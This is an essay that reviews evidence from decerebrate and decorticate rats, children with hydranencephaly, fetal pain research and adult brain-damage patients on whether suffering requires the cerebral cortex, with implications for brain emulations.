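In the 1970s, Joseph Huston and Alexander Borbély removed the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and basal ganglia from rats, leaving the thalamus, hypothalamus and brainstem. The rats could not feed themselves, but they learned to repeat a simple movement when it triggered electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus, which intact rats also work for. The experiments did not test pain, but they show that neither the cortex nor the amygdala is necessary for learning to repeat a rewarded action, at least when the reward is direct stimulation of the brain.

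### Without the forebrain

Woodworth and Sherrington studied cats soon after decerebration, when the shock of surgery can hide abilities that later return. Later researchers kept decerebrate rats alive for much longer by tube-feeding them. Woods (1964) described nine that survived for 29 to 98 days. They could stand, walk, groom and right themselves when they fell. They reacted vigorously to painful stimuli, but they would not look for food even when starving.

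In Woolf (1984), such rats responded to injury by turning towards the injured place, crying out, and attacking or fleeing. These reactions combine information about where the injury is with movements of the whole body, so they are much more complex than a spinal reflex. They stopped when the stimulus stopped, and the rats then behaved as though nothing had happened, although the injured limb's withdrawal reflexes stayed unusually sensitive for up to six weeks.

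An intact rat with an injured paw usually guards it and behaves differently for some time. In Woolf's rats, the injury still affected the spinal cord weeks later, but by then it seemed to affect behaviour only when someone touched the paw. One explanation is that the forebrain turns brief reactions into a lasting state, which may be the suffering that most concerns us. Another is that the rats felt pain for as long as each stimulus lasted and lacked only the structures that would have prolonged it.

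Woolf recommended decerebrate rats partly because using them avoids the ethical problems of experiments on intact animals. This is true only if decerebrate rats feel nothing, which is disputed. His own descriptions of the rats crying out and fleeing would lead many people to doubt that. An emulation team would make a similar assumption if it silenced a model's forebrain and then treated burning the model's paws as harmless.

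Taste experiments show a similar gap between reacting and learning. When Grill and Norgren (1978) put bitter quinine in the mouths of decerebrate rats, the rats gaped and shook their heads as intact rats do. But they did not learn to reject a taste that the researchers repeatedly paired with illness, which intact rats learn very easily. The brainstem could therefore produce the expression of disgust without being able to learn to produce it for a new taste.

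These results are weaker evidence against Merker than they may seem. Decerebration disconnects or damages much of the upper brainstem, which he thinks supports feeling, so he could accept that many decerebrate animals feel nothing and still hold that decorticate animals suffer. If decerebrate animals do suffer, feeling requires even less of the brain than he proposes.

### Two kinds of cry

A rat given an electric shock to its tail may cry both during the shock and after it ends. George Borszcz has used these cries to separate two levels of response to pain. The cries during the shock depend on the medulla, and the cries after it depend on the forebrain. *Techniques for assessing knee joint pain in arthritis* (Neugebauer, Han and colleagues, 2007) uses the same distinction and traces the later cries to the limbic forebrain, a group of structures involved in emotion that includes the amygdala.

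One kind of cry can also change without the other in intact animals. *Mice Lacking Serotonin 2C Receptors Have increased Affective Responses to Aversive Stimuli* compared eight normal mice with eight that lacked one of the receptors for serotonin, a chemical messenger, using shocks from 0.04 to 1.6 milliamps. In the mice without the receptor, only the later cries, which researchers associate with emotion, increased. Many researchers therefore treat the later cries as a measure of how unpleasant a shock is, and the earlier ones as closer to a reflex.

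This distinction fits Woolf's observations well. His decerebrate rats, which had lost the forebrain, stopped reacting when the stimulus ended. If only the cries that continue after the stimulus express suffering, decerebrate rats may cry without suffering.

This does not show that the cortex produces the suffering, because the forebrain also includes the amygdala and hypothalamus. These lie mostly or entirely beneath the cortex, and surgeons try to spare them when they remove it. The later cries could therefore survive decortication. If they did, the cortex would not be needed for the cries that researchers treat as the closest measure of suffering. A direct test would be to shock decorticate rats and listen for both kinds of cry.

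An animal's cries also may not show what it feels. Some mechanism must sustain a cry that continues after a shock, but that mechanism might work without any feeling. A shock might also feel terrible for the second it lasts, even if the animal is silent afterwards.

### Formalin and morphine

Shocks are brief, but many of the pains that worry people most last for hours or longer. To produce a longer pain, researchers inject dilute formalin, a formaldehyde solution, under the skin of the paw. *The formalin test* (1977) introduced this method in rats and cats, and noted that the painful stimulus is continuous.

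Ronaghi, Ebrahimzadeh and Haghparast (2011), in *Contribution of the Nucleus Cuneiformis to the Antinociceptive Effects of Systemic Morphine*, describe a common way to score the test. In each five-minute block, an observer records how many seconds the rat rests the paw lightly on the floor (t₁), holds it in the air (t₂), and licks, bites or shakes it (t₃). The score is

(t₁ + 2t₂ + 3t₃) / 300.

The score runs from 0, for a rat that stands normally throughout, to 3, for one that never stops licking, biting or shaking the paw. A rat that spends one minute of a five-minute period licking the paw, two minutes holding it up and two standing normally scores 1.4. Scores are usually high for the first few minutes, fall, and then rise again for most of an hour.

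Matthies and Franklin (1992) gave the formalin test to decerebrate rats and found that they still showed the usual pain behaviour. *Neural mechanisms of pain and opioid analgesia in the formalin test* (1992), a McGill University thesis that used cuts at a series of levels, reached the same conclusion and described the response as "complete within the brainstem". The spinal cord alone produces much less of the response. According to *Standardization of the rat paw formalin test for the evaluation of analgesics*, cutting the cord abolished the late phase but only partly reduced flinching in the early phase.

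These results can be reconciled with Woolf's, in which rats stopped reacting when the stimulus stopped. Formalin keeps irritating the paw, so the stimulus continues, and a decerebrate rat could react for an hour without having any state that outlasts its cause.

More surprisingly, Matthies and Franklin found that morphine, which normally reduces the response to formalin, did not do so in decerebrate rats. Perhaps morphine works by relieving suffering that arises in the forebrain, and the decerebrate rats had no suffering to relieve. Their responses to formalin would then be reflexes that morphine does not suppress at these doses.

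Alternatively, the cut may have removed the route by which morphine relieves pain and left the pain in place. Ronaghi and colleagues, for example, destroyed or numbed the nucleus cuneiformis, a cell group next to the periaqueductal gray, and then gave rats morphine and formalin. The morphine worked less well than usual between 15 and 60 minutes after the formalin injection. In rats that received no morphine, the same damage did not significantly change the response to formalin. The nucleus therefore contributes to morphine's relief but is not necessary for the response to formalin, so morphine's weaker effect is not evidence that rats without the nucleus feel no pain.

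It is unclear which part of the brain the decerebrate rats needed for relief. Ronaghi and colleagues cite earlier work in which damage to the medullary region that sends control signals down to the spinal cord weakened morphine's effect on a simple tail reflex but not on the formalin response. Damage to the amygdala does weaken morphine's effect in the formalin test, which suggests that the drug acts partly through the forebrain. However, the part the rats needed may be in the midbrain. Ronaghi and colleagues describe the cut as passing in front of the pons, which would also separate the midbrain's periaqueductal gray from the medulla, and morphine injected into the periaqueductal gray of intact rats relieves formalin pain.

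We can't tell from these results whether the decerebrate rats were suffering. But if they were, decerebration had removed a normal means of relieving their pain. A painkiller's failure in an animal without a forebrain is therefore no reason to assume that the animal feels no pain.

### Could it all happen without feeling?

Many people would say that an animal that flees from a shock and later avoids its source must have felt something. This inference assumes that the animal's brain produces the behaviour in roughly the way ours does. Shiller makes this point in reply to a commenter who objects that AI systems trained by trial and error also learn to avoid things, though many people think they feel nothing. We cannot make the same assumption about an AI system, and the question here is whether it still holds for a decorticate rat.

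Learning to avoid harm is not enough by itself to show that an animal feels pain, because the spinal cord can do a simple version of it. Grau, Barstow and Joynes (1998) cut the spinal cords of rats and then shocked a hind leg whenever it dropped below a certain height. The rats learned to hold the leg up, although the part of the cord controlling the leg had no connection to the brain. Kolb and Whishaw's decorticate rats learned a more complex response, since they had to identify an object and move their whole bodies away from it.

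Another commenter compares decorticate rats with people who have blindsight. Perhaps a decorticate rat's midbrain detects an injury and organises an escape, but the rat feels no pain because that experience depended on the cortex. The rat would then behave much like an intact rat without feeling the pain that an intact rat feels.

Shiller thinks this is plausible, but points out that the rats are much more capable than people with blindsight. As he understands it, human blindsight is subtle, and nobody could use it to walk into a kitchen and fetch a glass of water. If rats can do things this complex without consciousness, he argues, we should question whether consciousness ever affects what rats do, and then why we think intact rats are conscious at all.

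The first part of his reply underestimates blindsight. In 2008 Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues described a man whose strokes had destroyed the primary visual cortex on both sides of his brain. He was blind by every ordinary test, yet he walked down a corridor full of obstacles without hitting any. Nicholas Humphrey studied a monkey, Helen, who had lost almost all her primary visual cortex. After years of practice, she could move quickly around a cluttered room and pick up crumbs from the floor.

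However, the man and the monkey still had the rest of their cortex, which may have helped them, whereas a decorticate rat has none. People with blindsight also tend to use it only when someone asks them to guess or sets them a task, while decorticate rats explore and look for food without prompting. Decerebrate rats are more like people with blindsight in this respect, because they mostly act only in response to a stimulus. It is also uncertain whether blindsight is unconscious. The philosopher Ian Phillips argues that people with blindsight have faint conscious vision and are reluctant to call it seeing.

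The second part of the reply is stronger, but consciousness might still arise in a rat's cortex and help only with complex planning. Losing that consciousness would then make little difference to the simple tasks researchers usually set. Shiller accepts that this would undermine his conclusion, but he finds it odd that a rat would feel pain without needing the pain to make it avoid harm. This is less odd than it sounds, because people who touch a hot stove often pull their hand away before it hurts. The pain seems to matter more for what they do afterwards, such as protecting the hand and staying away from the stove.

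The decorticate rats that stayed away from the source of the shocks did more than react in the moment, so blindsight explains their behaviour less well than it explains that of Woolf's decerebrate rats. I would give real weight to the possibility that decorticate rats suffer. I would give less weight to the possibility that decerebrate rats do, but not so little that I would ignore it.

### How soon abilities return

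A decorticate rat tested months after surgery has had time to adapt, and its brainstem might have acquired feeling since the operation. When a commenter raised this possibility, Shiller replied that, according to Whishaw, many basic abilities return within hours, although the rats also learn to cope with their losses over a longer period. The anaesthetic accounts for part of the delay. Little new wiring can grow in a few hours, so the structures under the cortex could probably support these abilities all along.

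Cortical spreading depression is the closest experimenters have come to switching off a living animal's whole cortex. They apply potassium chloride to the surface of the brain, which sets off a slow wave that silences neurons for minutes. Repeated waves can disable much of the cortex for hours. Jan Bureš and Olga Burešová used the technique on rats from the 1950s onwards. With both hemispheres affected, the rats stopped performing learned avoidance responses but still tried to escape from the shock. The waves can spread to structures beneath the cortex, so disabling the cortex may not account for the whole effect.

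The rats may have stopped avoiding the shock because they could no longer use what they had learned with a working cortex, not because the shock had stopped hurting. Kolb and Whishaw's rats, by contrast, learned to avoid shocks after their cortex had been removed. A similar loss of avoidance is therefore likely if a team silences an emulated mouse's cortex for a short experiment. The mouse might walk up to a hotplate that had burned it the day before, then struggle to get away from the heat.

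## Children born without most of their cortex

Experiments on rats and dogs cannot show what a person would feel without a cortex. The closest evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres die before birth and fluid takes their place. Doctors have often assumed that these children are in a vegetative state, but many parents say their children enjoy things, recognise people and feel pain.

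### What hydranencephaly destroys

Fewer than one newborn in 10,000 has hydranencephaly. According to *Hydranencephaly in a Newborn*, it often results from a blockage of both internal carotid arteries, typically in the second trimester, which cuts off the hemispheres' blood supply. *A rare variation of hydranencephaly* (Wijerathne, Rathnayake and Ranaraja, 2014) describes how Ronald Myers produced the condition in monkeys. He tied off blood vessels in the necks of fetuses, returned them to the womb and examined their brains after birth.

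The thalamus, basal ganglia, brainstem and cerebellum usually survive. Small pieces of cortex often survive too, because arteries at the back of the brain supply them. Merker lists tissue on the underside of the occipital lobe, at the base of the temporal lobe, and along the midline, sometimes as far forward as the frontal cortex.

These remnants matter because if a child has a working piece of cortex, the child's pain is little evidence of what the brainstem can do alone. In *Consciousness* (2014), the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch ask, without answering, whether an isolated island of working brain tissue could support some limited awareness, perhaps only of sound or pain. Merker doubts that the remnants do much in hydranencephaly, because they may have no connection to the thalamus and autopsies sometimes show that they are largely scar tissue.

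Anencephaly is a different condition, in which much of the forebrain and the top of the skull never form. Most babies with it die within hours or days. Merker uses the word more broadly, to include hydranencephaly.

A newborn with hydranencephaly can look healthy. The baby sucks, swallows and moves its limbs, so the behaviour of a normal newborn may owe little to the cortex. Doctors sometimes discover the condition only months later, when stiff or floppy muscles, seizures and poor vision become obvious. Pavone, Praticò and colleagues (2014), in *Hydranencephaly*, state that most affected children die before birth, but some survivors live for decades. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, traced 357 people through a support group, the oldest of whom was 33. The group's figures probably overstate a newborn's chances of survival, since parents whose baby died within days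 had less reason to join.

### Observations at home

In *Consciousness in congenitally decorticate children*, Shewmon, Holmes and Byrne (1999) examined four children at home with their caregivers. Neurologists had predicted that all four would remain in a permanent vegetative state, but the researchers judged them all to be conscious.

According to the summary of observations in Coppola (2023), *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness*, the children told toys apart and played with them, preferred certain music, became anxious around unfamiliar people, and showed a basic form of empathy. Each child had small remnants of cortex. Andersson (2020), in *Are children who are born without a cerebral cortex conscious?*, writes that the children seemed capable of both joy and suffering.

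Most of this behaviour concerns recognition, preference and mood, so it is only indirect evidence of pain. If the children are conscious at all, it would be surprising for them to enjoy music but not feel pain. Shewmon and colleagues also argued that someone who studies animal behaviour would readily attribute basic experiences such as pain to an animal that acted this way. It is fair to judge the children and animals by the same standard, but a critic of the brainstem view might also doubt that the animal has these experiences.

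In 2003 Merker joined an internet group for parents of children with hydranencephaly and read more than 26,000 of their messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and recorded four hours of video. The children were ten months to five years old. According to Bower's *Consciousness in the Raw*, each had been born without roughly 80% of the brain.

The children smiled and laughed when pleased. When something upset them, they fussed, arched their backs and cried with varying intensity. A familiar adult could lead a child from smiling through giggling to great excitement. Some children kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on favourite toys. Merker did not test their reactions to injury, so the fussing and crying are the closest thing to pain behaviour that he observed.

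Merker gives particular weight to the children's absence seizures. One parent described a child in a seizure as "off talking with the angels", and parents told him they could easily see when a child had come back. Aleman and Merker later argued that the child must be coming back to consciousness, because the child was not asleep during the seizure. But a seizure that disrupts the brainstem would also interrupt reflexes, so a child with no feelings would seem to go away and return in the same way. Nobody had studied the physiology of these episodes in hydranencephaly when Aleman and Merker wrote.

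### What caregivers reported about pain

Aleman and Merker's survey is the largest body of evidence. Between March 2006 and May 2007, 108 primary caregivers completed an online questionnaire, 29 of them about a child who had died. Most of the 408 questions dealt with practical care, but 106 were about behaviour that might bear on consciousness. The table gives some of the results.

| Question about the child | Caregivers who answered | Answered yes |
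|---|---|---|
| Does the child feel pain? | 92 | 96% |
| Does the child cry? | 99 | 91% |
| Can one person comfort the child more than another? | 96 | 89% |
| Does the child turn its head to sound? | 96 | 86% |
| Is the child aware of its surroundings? | 97 | 81% |
| Does the child reach for objects? | 90 | 26% |
| Does the child show awareness of its own body? | 90 | 24% |
| Have you ever seen the child turn to, touch or rub a part that hurt? | 90 | 9% |

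When asked how their child showed pain, 85 caregivers wrote an answer, and 70 mentioned some form of crying, from whimpering to screaming. A few mentioned stiffening, grimacing or flinching, and four said pain could trigger a seizure.

Almost all the caregivers thought that the child felt pain, but very few had ever seen the child attend to the place that hurt. Severe motor disability explains much of why they rarely saw this. Most of these children have something like cerebral palsy, and a child who cannot reach for a toy is unlikely to rub a bruised knee. Poor eyesight also gives a child less reason to look at an injury.

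Disability doesn't explain as well why the children didn't turn towards the source of pain, because most of them turned their heads to sounds. Woolf's decerebrate rats had even less of their brains and still turned towards an injury. On Merker's theory, we might expect the children to do the same, since the midbrain has its own map of the body. Perhaps the human midbrain relies more on the cortex to locate an injury than the rat's does. Or perhaps caregivers were often thinking of pains inside the body, such as those from reflux or constipation, where there is nothing obvious to turn towards.

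The low figure is weak evidence against suffering, because a child can be in severe pain without being able to locate it. Young babies with a normal cortex also scream without rubbing the place that hurts.

The high figure is not strong evidence for it either, because caregivers inferred pain from crying. About eighteen said the child was not aware of its surroundings, but only about four said it did not feel pain. Some may have believed that the child felt pain but was otherwise unaware, or they may have meant only that it cried when hurt.

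### Could the surviving cortex explain it?

Aleman and Merker answer this objection by comparing hearing with vision. Part of the visual cortex often survives in hydranencephaly, but the auditory cortex rarely does. If the remnants were responsible for what the children can do, the children should see better than they hear. Caregivers reported the opposite. Of 95 who answered, 93% said the child could hear and none said the child could not. Only 31% gave an unqualified yes when asked whether the child could see.

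The structures beneath the cortex explain this pattern better. The brainstem's hearing pathways are intact, while the optic nerve depends on an artery that the condition usually affects.

The comparison is good evidence that the children can respond to sound without auditory cortex, but it is less useful as evidence about pain. A damaged optic nerve would impair a child's sight even if the visual cortex worked, so poor sight does not show that the remaining cortex is inactive. The anterior cingulate cortex also lies along the midline, where some tissue may survive, so a few of these children could still have part of a cortical pain area.

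Children with no cortex at all avoid this problem, but they are very rare. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl with anencephaly whose behaviour he had filmed. She smiled as human babies do, and remnants of cortex cannot explain it. Merker reports that a microscopic examination after her death found no neural tissue above the thalamus, and that even the thalamus had not been functional.

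Coppola describes a more recent case, a three-year-old girl in whom brain scans showed no cortex. Doctors who had seen her told him that she was not in a vegetative state. She recognised her mother's voice, laughed, cried and played. She also seemed to feel pain without locating its source, which fits what caregivers in the survey reported. This is the most relevant case for the brainstem view, but much of the account comes from doctors' recollections rather than formal tests. A scan might also miss a small amount of surviving tissue.

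### Could the caregivers be mistaken?

Parents who love a severely disabled child may see more in the child's behaviour than is there. Aleman and Merker reply that biased parents would have given different answers. 91% said they had never seen the child turn to a sore spot, though they could easily have said they had, and 74% said the child did not give hugs or kisses. Caregivers also correctly identified vision as the weaker sense, though few are likely to have known the neurological reason.

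This makes it less likely that the caregivers invented behaviour, but they may still have misinterpreted it, because a parent can describe a scream accurately and be wrong about what the child feels.

Recruitment is another weakness. The support forums had about 200 families, and those who saw little response in their child may have been less likely to join or to answer the survey. Aleman had founded the group and Merker belonged to it, so neither was an outsider. Their claim that they have no reason to think the sample unrepresentative is too generous.

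However, a biased sample matters less here than in most surveys. It could badly distort an estimate of how many of these children are conscious, but we would need only one clear case to show that subcortical structures can be sufficient for pain. Finding a clear case is difficult, and a larger or more representative survey of parents would not solve that problem.

The sample could also understate the abilities these children can develop, if those in institutions receive too little attention. Shewmon and colleagues suggested that a prediction of permanent unconsciousness can be self-fulfilling in this way. Coppola mentions a 32-year-old woman whose doctors diagnosed a vegetative state even though her face showed joy when she heard music.

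### Crying without feeling

The brainstem may be able to produce crying without any feeling. Nigel Pedersen takes this view in a comment on Gualtiero Piccinini's blog post *Phenomenal Consciousness without Cerebral Cortex?*. He notes that babies with anencephaly smile, cry, startle at sounds and reject unpleasant food, and he considers it clear that they are not conscious. He offers no independent way to tell that they feel nothing. But his examples show why Gamper's case can be read either way, because a smile made without a cortex could be a sign of feeling or an automatic product of the brainstem.

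Much of the crying in hydranencephaly seems more flexible than this, because it depends on who is present and what has just happened. Caregivers described children who cried when a stranger touched them but grew quiet when a relative picked them up, and children who squealed until someone came back into the room. The children must have learned to tell familiar people from strangers. Learning could still alter an automatic cry, as it altered the leg movements of Grau's spinal rats, but the children's learning makes it harder to dismiss all this behaviour as a fixed reflex.

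*Methodological issues in consciousness research* discusses an argument by Smith that also relies on how these children respond to caregivers and strangers. Smith thinks the children have experiences but lack the usual ability to use them in thought and action. If so, they would be in something like the raw state that Derbyshire distinguishes from explicit pain. *Methodological issues* calls the argument a "cold case" because researchers have largely ignored it when comparing theories of consciousness.

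Piccinini proposed a test based on sleep rather than crying. He would count it as evidence of experience if the children's sleep had phases like those of normal sleep, including the rapid eye movements that often accompany dreams. The mother of an eight-year-old girl with hydranencephaly told him she often saw such movements. The test is weak because the brainstem plays a large part in producing sleep with rapid eye movements and may do so without any dream.

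Researchers could compare the children's responses to a necessary heel prick and to a light touch, recording whether the crying differs, how long it continues afterwards, and whether a familiar person can shorten it. Even a clear difference would not prove that a child feels pain, but it would be better evidence than a parent's memory of crying.

### Brains that never had a cortex

In hydranencephaly, the brainstem has years to develop without a cortex and may acquire abilities it normally lacks. The neurologist Steven Novella stresses this kind of adaptation but denies that anyone without a cortex is conscious, according to Mind Matters (2026), an advocacy site that rejects the idea that the brain produces the mind. A grandmother whose letter appears in Piccinini's *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex* argues instead that losing connections must differ from never having had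 them, and that her granddaughter's brainstem had adapted to support consciousness.

Shewmon and colleagues also suggested that the children's abilities might reflect unusual development in structures beneath the cortex. Merker rejected this explanation in 2007, but in 2014 he and Aleman wrote more cautiously that the upper brainstem might sustain consciousness on its own "in particular" where it never receives input from the cortex as it matures.

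Operations on monkeys offer a partial check. Coppola describes experiments that Karplus and Kreidl reported in 1914. They removed both hemispheres from each monkey in two operations, and seven monkeys survived for more than a day afterwards. Those whose ages were recorded were about a year old. Some cried as if in pain, and one removed a cotton bandage. Six of the seven were most capable the day after the second operation, so these reactions did not depend on a long recovery.

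The monkeys often showed no facial expression, whereas children with hydranencephaly have lively faces. Human adults who suffer massive damage to both hemispheres also tend to do far worse than these children. A brainstem that develops without a cortex may therefore acquire some extra abilities. The comparison with the monkeys is rough, because the operations sometimes left bits of cortex behind and at least one monkey also lost part of its basal ganglia.

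If even one of these children suffers without a working cortex, then not every mammalian brain needs a cortex to suffer. A team that silences the whole cortex of an emulated adult mouse would then need a specific reason to think that a brainstem that matured with a cortex cannot do what the child's does. But the team could not infer from these children that a mature brainstem could take over within seconds of losing its cortical input.

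These cases suggest how a team might misread the result of an intervention in an emulation. An emulated mouse that squeals after a burn but never licks or guards its paw may have lost only the ability to locate the injury.

### Pain before birth

A similar dispute concerns fetuses, because fibres from the thalamus begin to enter the developing cortex only at about 23 to 24 weeks of gestation. *Fetal Pain* (Dominsky and Solt, 2026) describes experiments from the 1990s in which doctors had to pass a needle into a fetus's blood supply. Stress hormones rose when the needle entered a site with nerves, but not when it entered the placental end of the umbilical cord, which has none. Giving the fetus fentanyl, an opioid, reduced the response. These results show nociception by about 18 to 20 weeks, but not that the fetus feels anything.

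Professional bodies still mostly reject the idea of early fetal pain. Britain's Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists considers it unlikely before 28 weeks, and the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists holds that it is impossible until at least 24 to 25 weeks. Fitzgerald (2024), in *RCOG update on fetal awareness*, supports the British position with studies of premature babies, which found that before about 33 weeks their grimaces after a heel prick were indistinguishable from those after a light touch.

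Derbyshire (2026), in *If we cannot be sure about fetal pain, what should we do?*, now thinks that subcortical structures might support an immediate kind of pain from about 18 weeks, although he denied this for years. Mohamed, Reissland and Anand (2024), in *An Evidence-Based Discussion of Fetal Pain and Stress*, go further and recommend anaesthesia for every fetus that undergoes an invasive procedure. Dominsky and Solt take a middle position, pointing out that even if pain does not need a mature cortex, the structures a fetus already has may not be enough for it. The same caution applies to hydranencephaly, but a five-year-old's brainstem is much more mature than a fetus's, so evidence against early fetal pain would not settle whether a five-year-old with hydranencephaly can suffer.

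### Pain relief for these children

Doctors have little specific guidance on pain relief in hydranencephaly. In *Unveiling what is absent within*, Tovar and Thoeny (2020) found only one earlier report on anaesthesia for these children, a 1974 account of an infant who received ketamine. They added the case of a boy who had three procedures under general anaesthesia between the ages of five months and about two and a half years.

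The boy took opioids at home as part of his palliative care. When surgeons inserted a feeding tube at 22 months, he received 1.2 mg of morphine, half his usual home dose. He became agitated afterwards and spent 24 days in hospital while doctors treated him for opioid withdrawal. Tovar and Thoeny recommend that any opioids given to children with his condition be short-acting, because these children are at risk of breathing problems. His doctors gave him pain relief, but Tovar and Thoeny do not discuss whether he could consciously feel pain.

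Merker reports that medical staff are often surprised when parents ask for pain relief for a child who is crying during an invasive procedure. In a commentary on Merker's article, the paediatrician K. J. S. Anand writes that patients with impaired cortical function are more likely to have pain than comparable patients, yet receive fewer painkillers.

Doctors can treat these children for pain without first knowing whether they are conscious. Derbyshire notes that in trials in the 1980s, newborns who received adequate pain relief had fewer complications and deaths after surgery, whether or not they consciously felt the operation. Those trials did not study hydranencephaly, but the harmful stress response they revealed may also occur in a child without a cortex. A doctor who withholds pain relief because a child has no cortex therefore takes a medical risk as well as a moral one.

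## Damage and electrical stimulation in adult human brains

Unlike a rat or a young child, an adult with brain damage can often say what hurts and how much. Adult patients are also a closer match for an emulation copied from an adult mouse, because their brains developed with a cortex and lost part of it later. If someone loses an area of cortex and still finds a burn agonising, that area is not necessary for pain, at least once the brain has had time to adapt. But nobody has lost the whole cortex and remained able to talk, so each case tests only part of it.

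### A man without the usual pain areas

Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), in *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, tested a man known as Roger, who had lost nearly all the tissue that the team in the opening example would silence. At 28 he survived herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral brain infection that destroyed about 90% of his insula, 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex and all of his amygdala, on both sides of the brain. Only a small part of the left insula survived, and an earlier study had found it disconnected from the rest of his brain. He had severe amnesia and could no longer smell or taste, but his intelligence, speech and attention were normal.

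Roger was 55 when the researchers asked him to hold a hand in circulating water at 0 °C, a standard way to cause intense pain safely. He did this four times on separate days, twice with each hand. Before each cold immersion he put the same hand in water at 33 °C. A curtain hid the tank, and nobody told him which temperature was coming. He used a slider to rate his pain continuously, rating its intensity on some trials and its unpleasantness on others. The researchers explained the difference by comparing the loudness of a radio with how much the sound bothers the listener. They repeated the instructions every 30 seconds because of his amnesia.

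His ratings stayed at or near zero in the warm water, but in the cold water they reached 10 out of 10 in three immersions and 8.7 in the fourth, which he ended before they could rise further. He kept his hand in the cold water for an average of 87 seconds, compared with 185 seconds for 29 healthy men who did the same test. In his shortest immersion he gave up after 37 seconds, when 90% of those men still had their hands in the water.

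Roger's other reactions fitted his ratings. His heart rate rose, and he shouted things like "I want it out!" An expert who watched silent video clips in random order saw signs of pain on his face when the water was cold but not when it was warm. Roger also seemed to understand what he was rating. In an interview, he said that pricking his finger for a diabetes test was painful but that he had to do it, and he agreed that this made it bother him less.

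Feinstein and colleagues conclude that the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala are not necessary for the suffering in pain. They had expected the damage to reduce Roger's pain, but his pain seemed excessive. They suggest that these areas mainly regulate pain, so without them he could no longer reduce it. If they are right, silencing the same areas in an emulation might make a burn feel worse.

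The evidence that Roger felt pain is much stronger than the evidence that he felt more of it than other people. The healthy men he was compared with had an average age of 29, and some gave up after 25 seconds while others lasted the full five minutes. Roger's facial expressions were about as intense as those of healthy men in a similar test. His shouting may show that he had trouble restraining his reactions, which would also make him withdraw his hand sooner. If he could accept a finger prick because it was necessary, he still had some control over how much pain bothered him.

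Roger had also kept a great deal of cortex. The infection spared the primary somatosensory cortex on both sides and the secondary somatosensory cortex on the left, as well as most of the thalamus and brainstem. Some tissue next to the anterior cingulate cortex also survived, in a region that often becomes active during pain. The researchers tried to scan his brain to find out which areas were producing his pain, but he could not keep still when it hurt. His case therefore shows that pain can survive without the usual targets, but not that it can survive without a cortex.

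The tests are also limited because they took place 27 years after the infection. Feinstein and colleagues think his brain probably reorganised to preserve the unpleasantness of pain. They argue that even if it did, the lost areas cannot be necessary, since other areas were able to take over. This is correct about what a brain can eventually do, but an emulation team would want to know what happens in the first few minutes after an area is silenced. Silencing an area might stop pain at first, even if a brain could adapt to its loss over years.

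### Why these areas looked essential

The insula and anterior cingulate cortex became targets largely because of brain scans, which don't reliably show whether someone is in pain. Scientific American's *The Battle over Pain in the Brain* describes a study led by Tim Salomons, who also worked on Roger's case. His team scanned two people born unable to feel pain and four healthy volunteers while pricking them with a pin. The usual pain areas responded similarly in both groups, which suggests that much of their activity reflects something else, such as attention to a sudden event.

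The neuroscientist Tor Wager objected that the study had not isolated the activity related to pain in the healthy volunteers. He thought the researchers should have made the stimulus stronger and compared how activity changed in each group. He also thinks that a particular pattern of activity across these areas could be specific to pain even if activity in any one of them is not. That would still not explain Roger's case, because his brain could not produce a normal pattern in areas it had lost.

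### Smaller injuries to the same areas

Surgeons have long treated severe chronic pain by destroying a small part of the anterior cingulate cortex on each side, an operation called cingulotomy. Many early patients said they could still feel the pain but were less distressed by it, as one would expect if this area produced the unpleasantness. But Feinstein and colleagues point out that most of the early studies had poor controls and no direct measurements of pain. In a later study, most patients reported a mild improvement after a year and dwelt on their pain less, but they still had significant pain.

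Only two studies had used controlled painful heat or cold to test people after a cingulotomy. In both, patients rated the pain as more intense and more unpleasant than before the operation. Perhaps the operation mainly reduces the worry that builds up over months of pain and does little to reduce the immediate pain of a burn. Researchers can test this more precisely in the same brain area in rodents. If this explanation is right, a similar intervention in a brain emulation might relieve pain from a lasting injury but not from a sudden one.

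Larger injuries can make people seem indifferent to pain. Some patients with damage to both anterior cingulate cortices have akinetic mutism, which means they barely move or speak and react little when hurt. The damage usually extends to a neighbouring area that helps start movements. Someone who cannot start a movement might be in pain without showing it, so these patients are much less informative than Roger.

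The best evidence that the insula matters comes from pain asymbolia, in which a person recognises a stimulus as painful but isn't bothered by it. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six people who had this condition soon after strokes that damaged the insula on one side. Nobody had replicated the finding when Feinstein and colleagues wrote, and the strokes often damaged neighbouring areas too. Injuries to the rear of the insula and the neighbouring operculum, the cortex that folds over the insula, sometimes have the opposite effect, causing agonising pain that lasts for years.

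The patients with asymbolia had recent strokes, while Roger had lived with his injury for decades, which may partly explain why the findings differ. If so, the asymbolia cases are a better guide to what happens just after a team silences an emulated insula, although the patients' damage was on only one side of the brain and extended beyond the insula.

There is less evidence about the amygdala. The best-known patient who lost it on both sides, Henry Molaison (H.M.), felt much less pain than normal from heat, but he may also have had damaged nerves in his skin. Roger had no amygdala and felt intense pain.

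### The thalamus as the place where pain becomes conscious

In 1911 the neurologists Henry Head and Gordon Holmes proposed that pain enters consciousness at the thalamus and that the cortex plays no essential part. They had examined patients with damage to the parietal lobe, which contains the somatosensory cortex. These patients had trouble judging the position, size or texture of things that touched them, but the damage usually did not permanently affect their ability to feel pain.

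They also studied people with damage in or near the thalamus who found a pinprick on one side of the body unbearable. They suggested that the cortex normally restrains the thalamus and that the injury had removed this restraint. Their theory resembles the suggestion that Roger had lost the areas that regulate his pain.

Merker, by contrast, thinks feeling can survive without most of the thalamus. On Head and Holmes's view, an animal without a thalamus or cortex might feel no pain. The difference matters less for an emulation, because a team could silence the cortex and leave the thalamus running.

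Their patients do not establish that the cortex is unnecessary for pain, because most had damage on only one side and kept their insula and anterior cingulate cortex. Later evidence does not establish this either. In a reply to Key's article on fish, Devor notes that removing the primary and secondary somatosensory cortex can increase or decrease pain but does not abolish it. Roger had lost the insula and anterior cingulate cortex but kept most of his somatosensory cortex. Each of the main cortical areas linked to pain therefore seems dispensable on its own, but no patient able to describe pain has lost all of them.

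But Head also wrote in 1920 that patients could lose the sense of pain if the damage to the cortex was recent, was still spreading or caused convulsions. A fresh injury can disturb distant parts of the brain that depended on the lost tissue, and the disturbance may fade as they adjust. If a team silenced an emulated cortex and saw pain vanish in the first minute, the pain might therefore return later in a long experiment.

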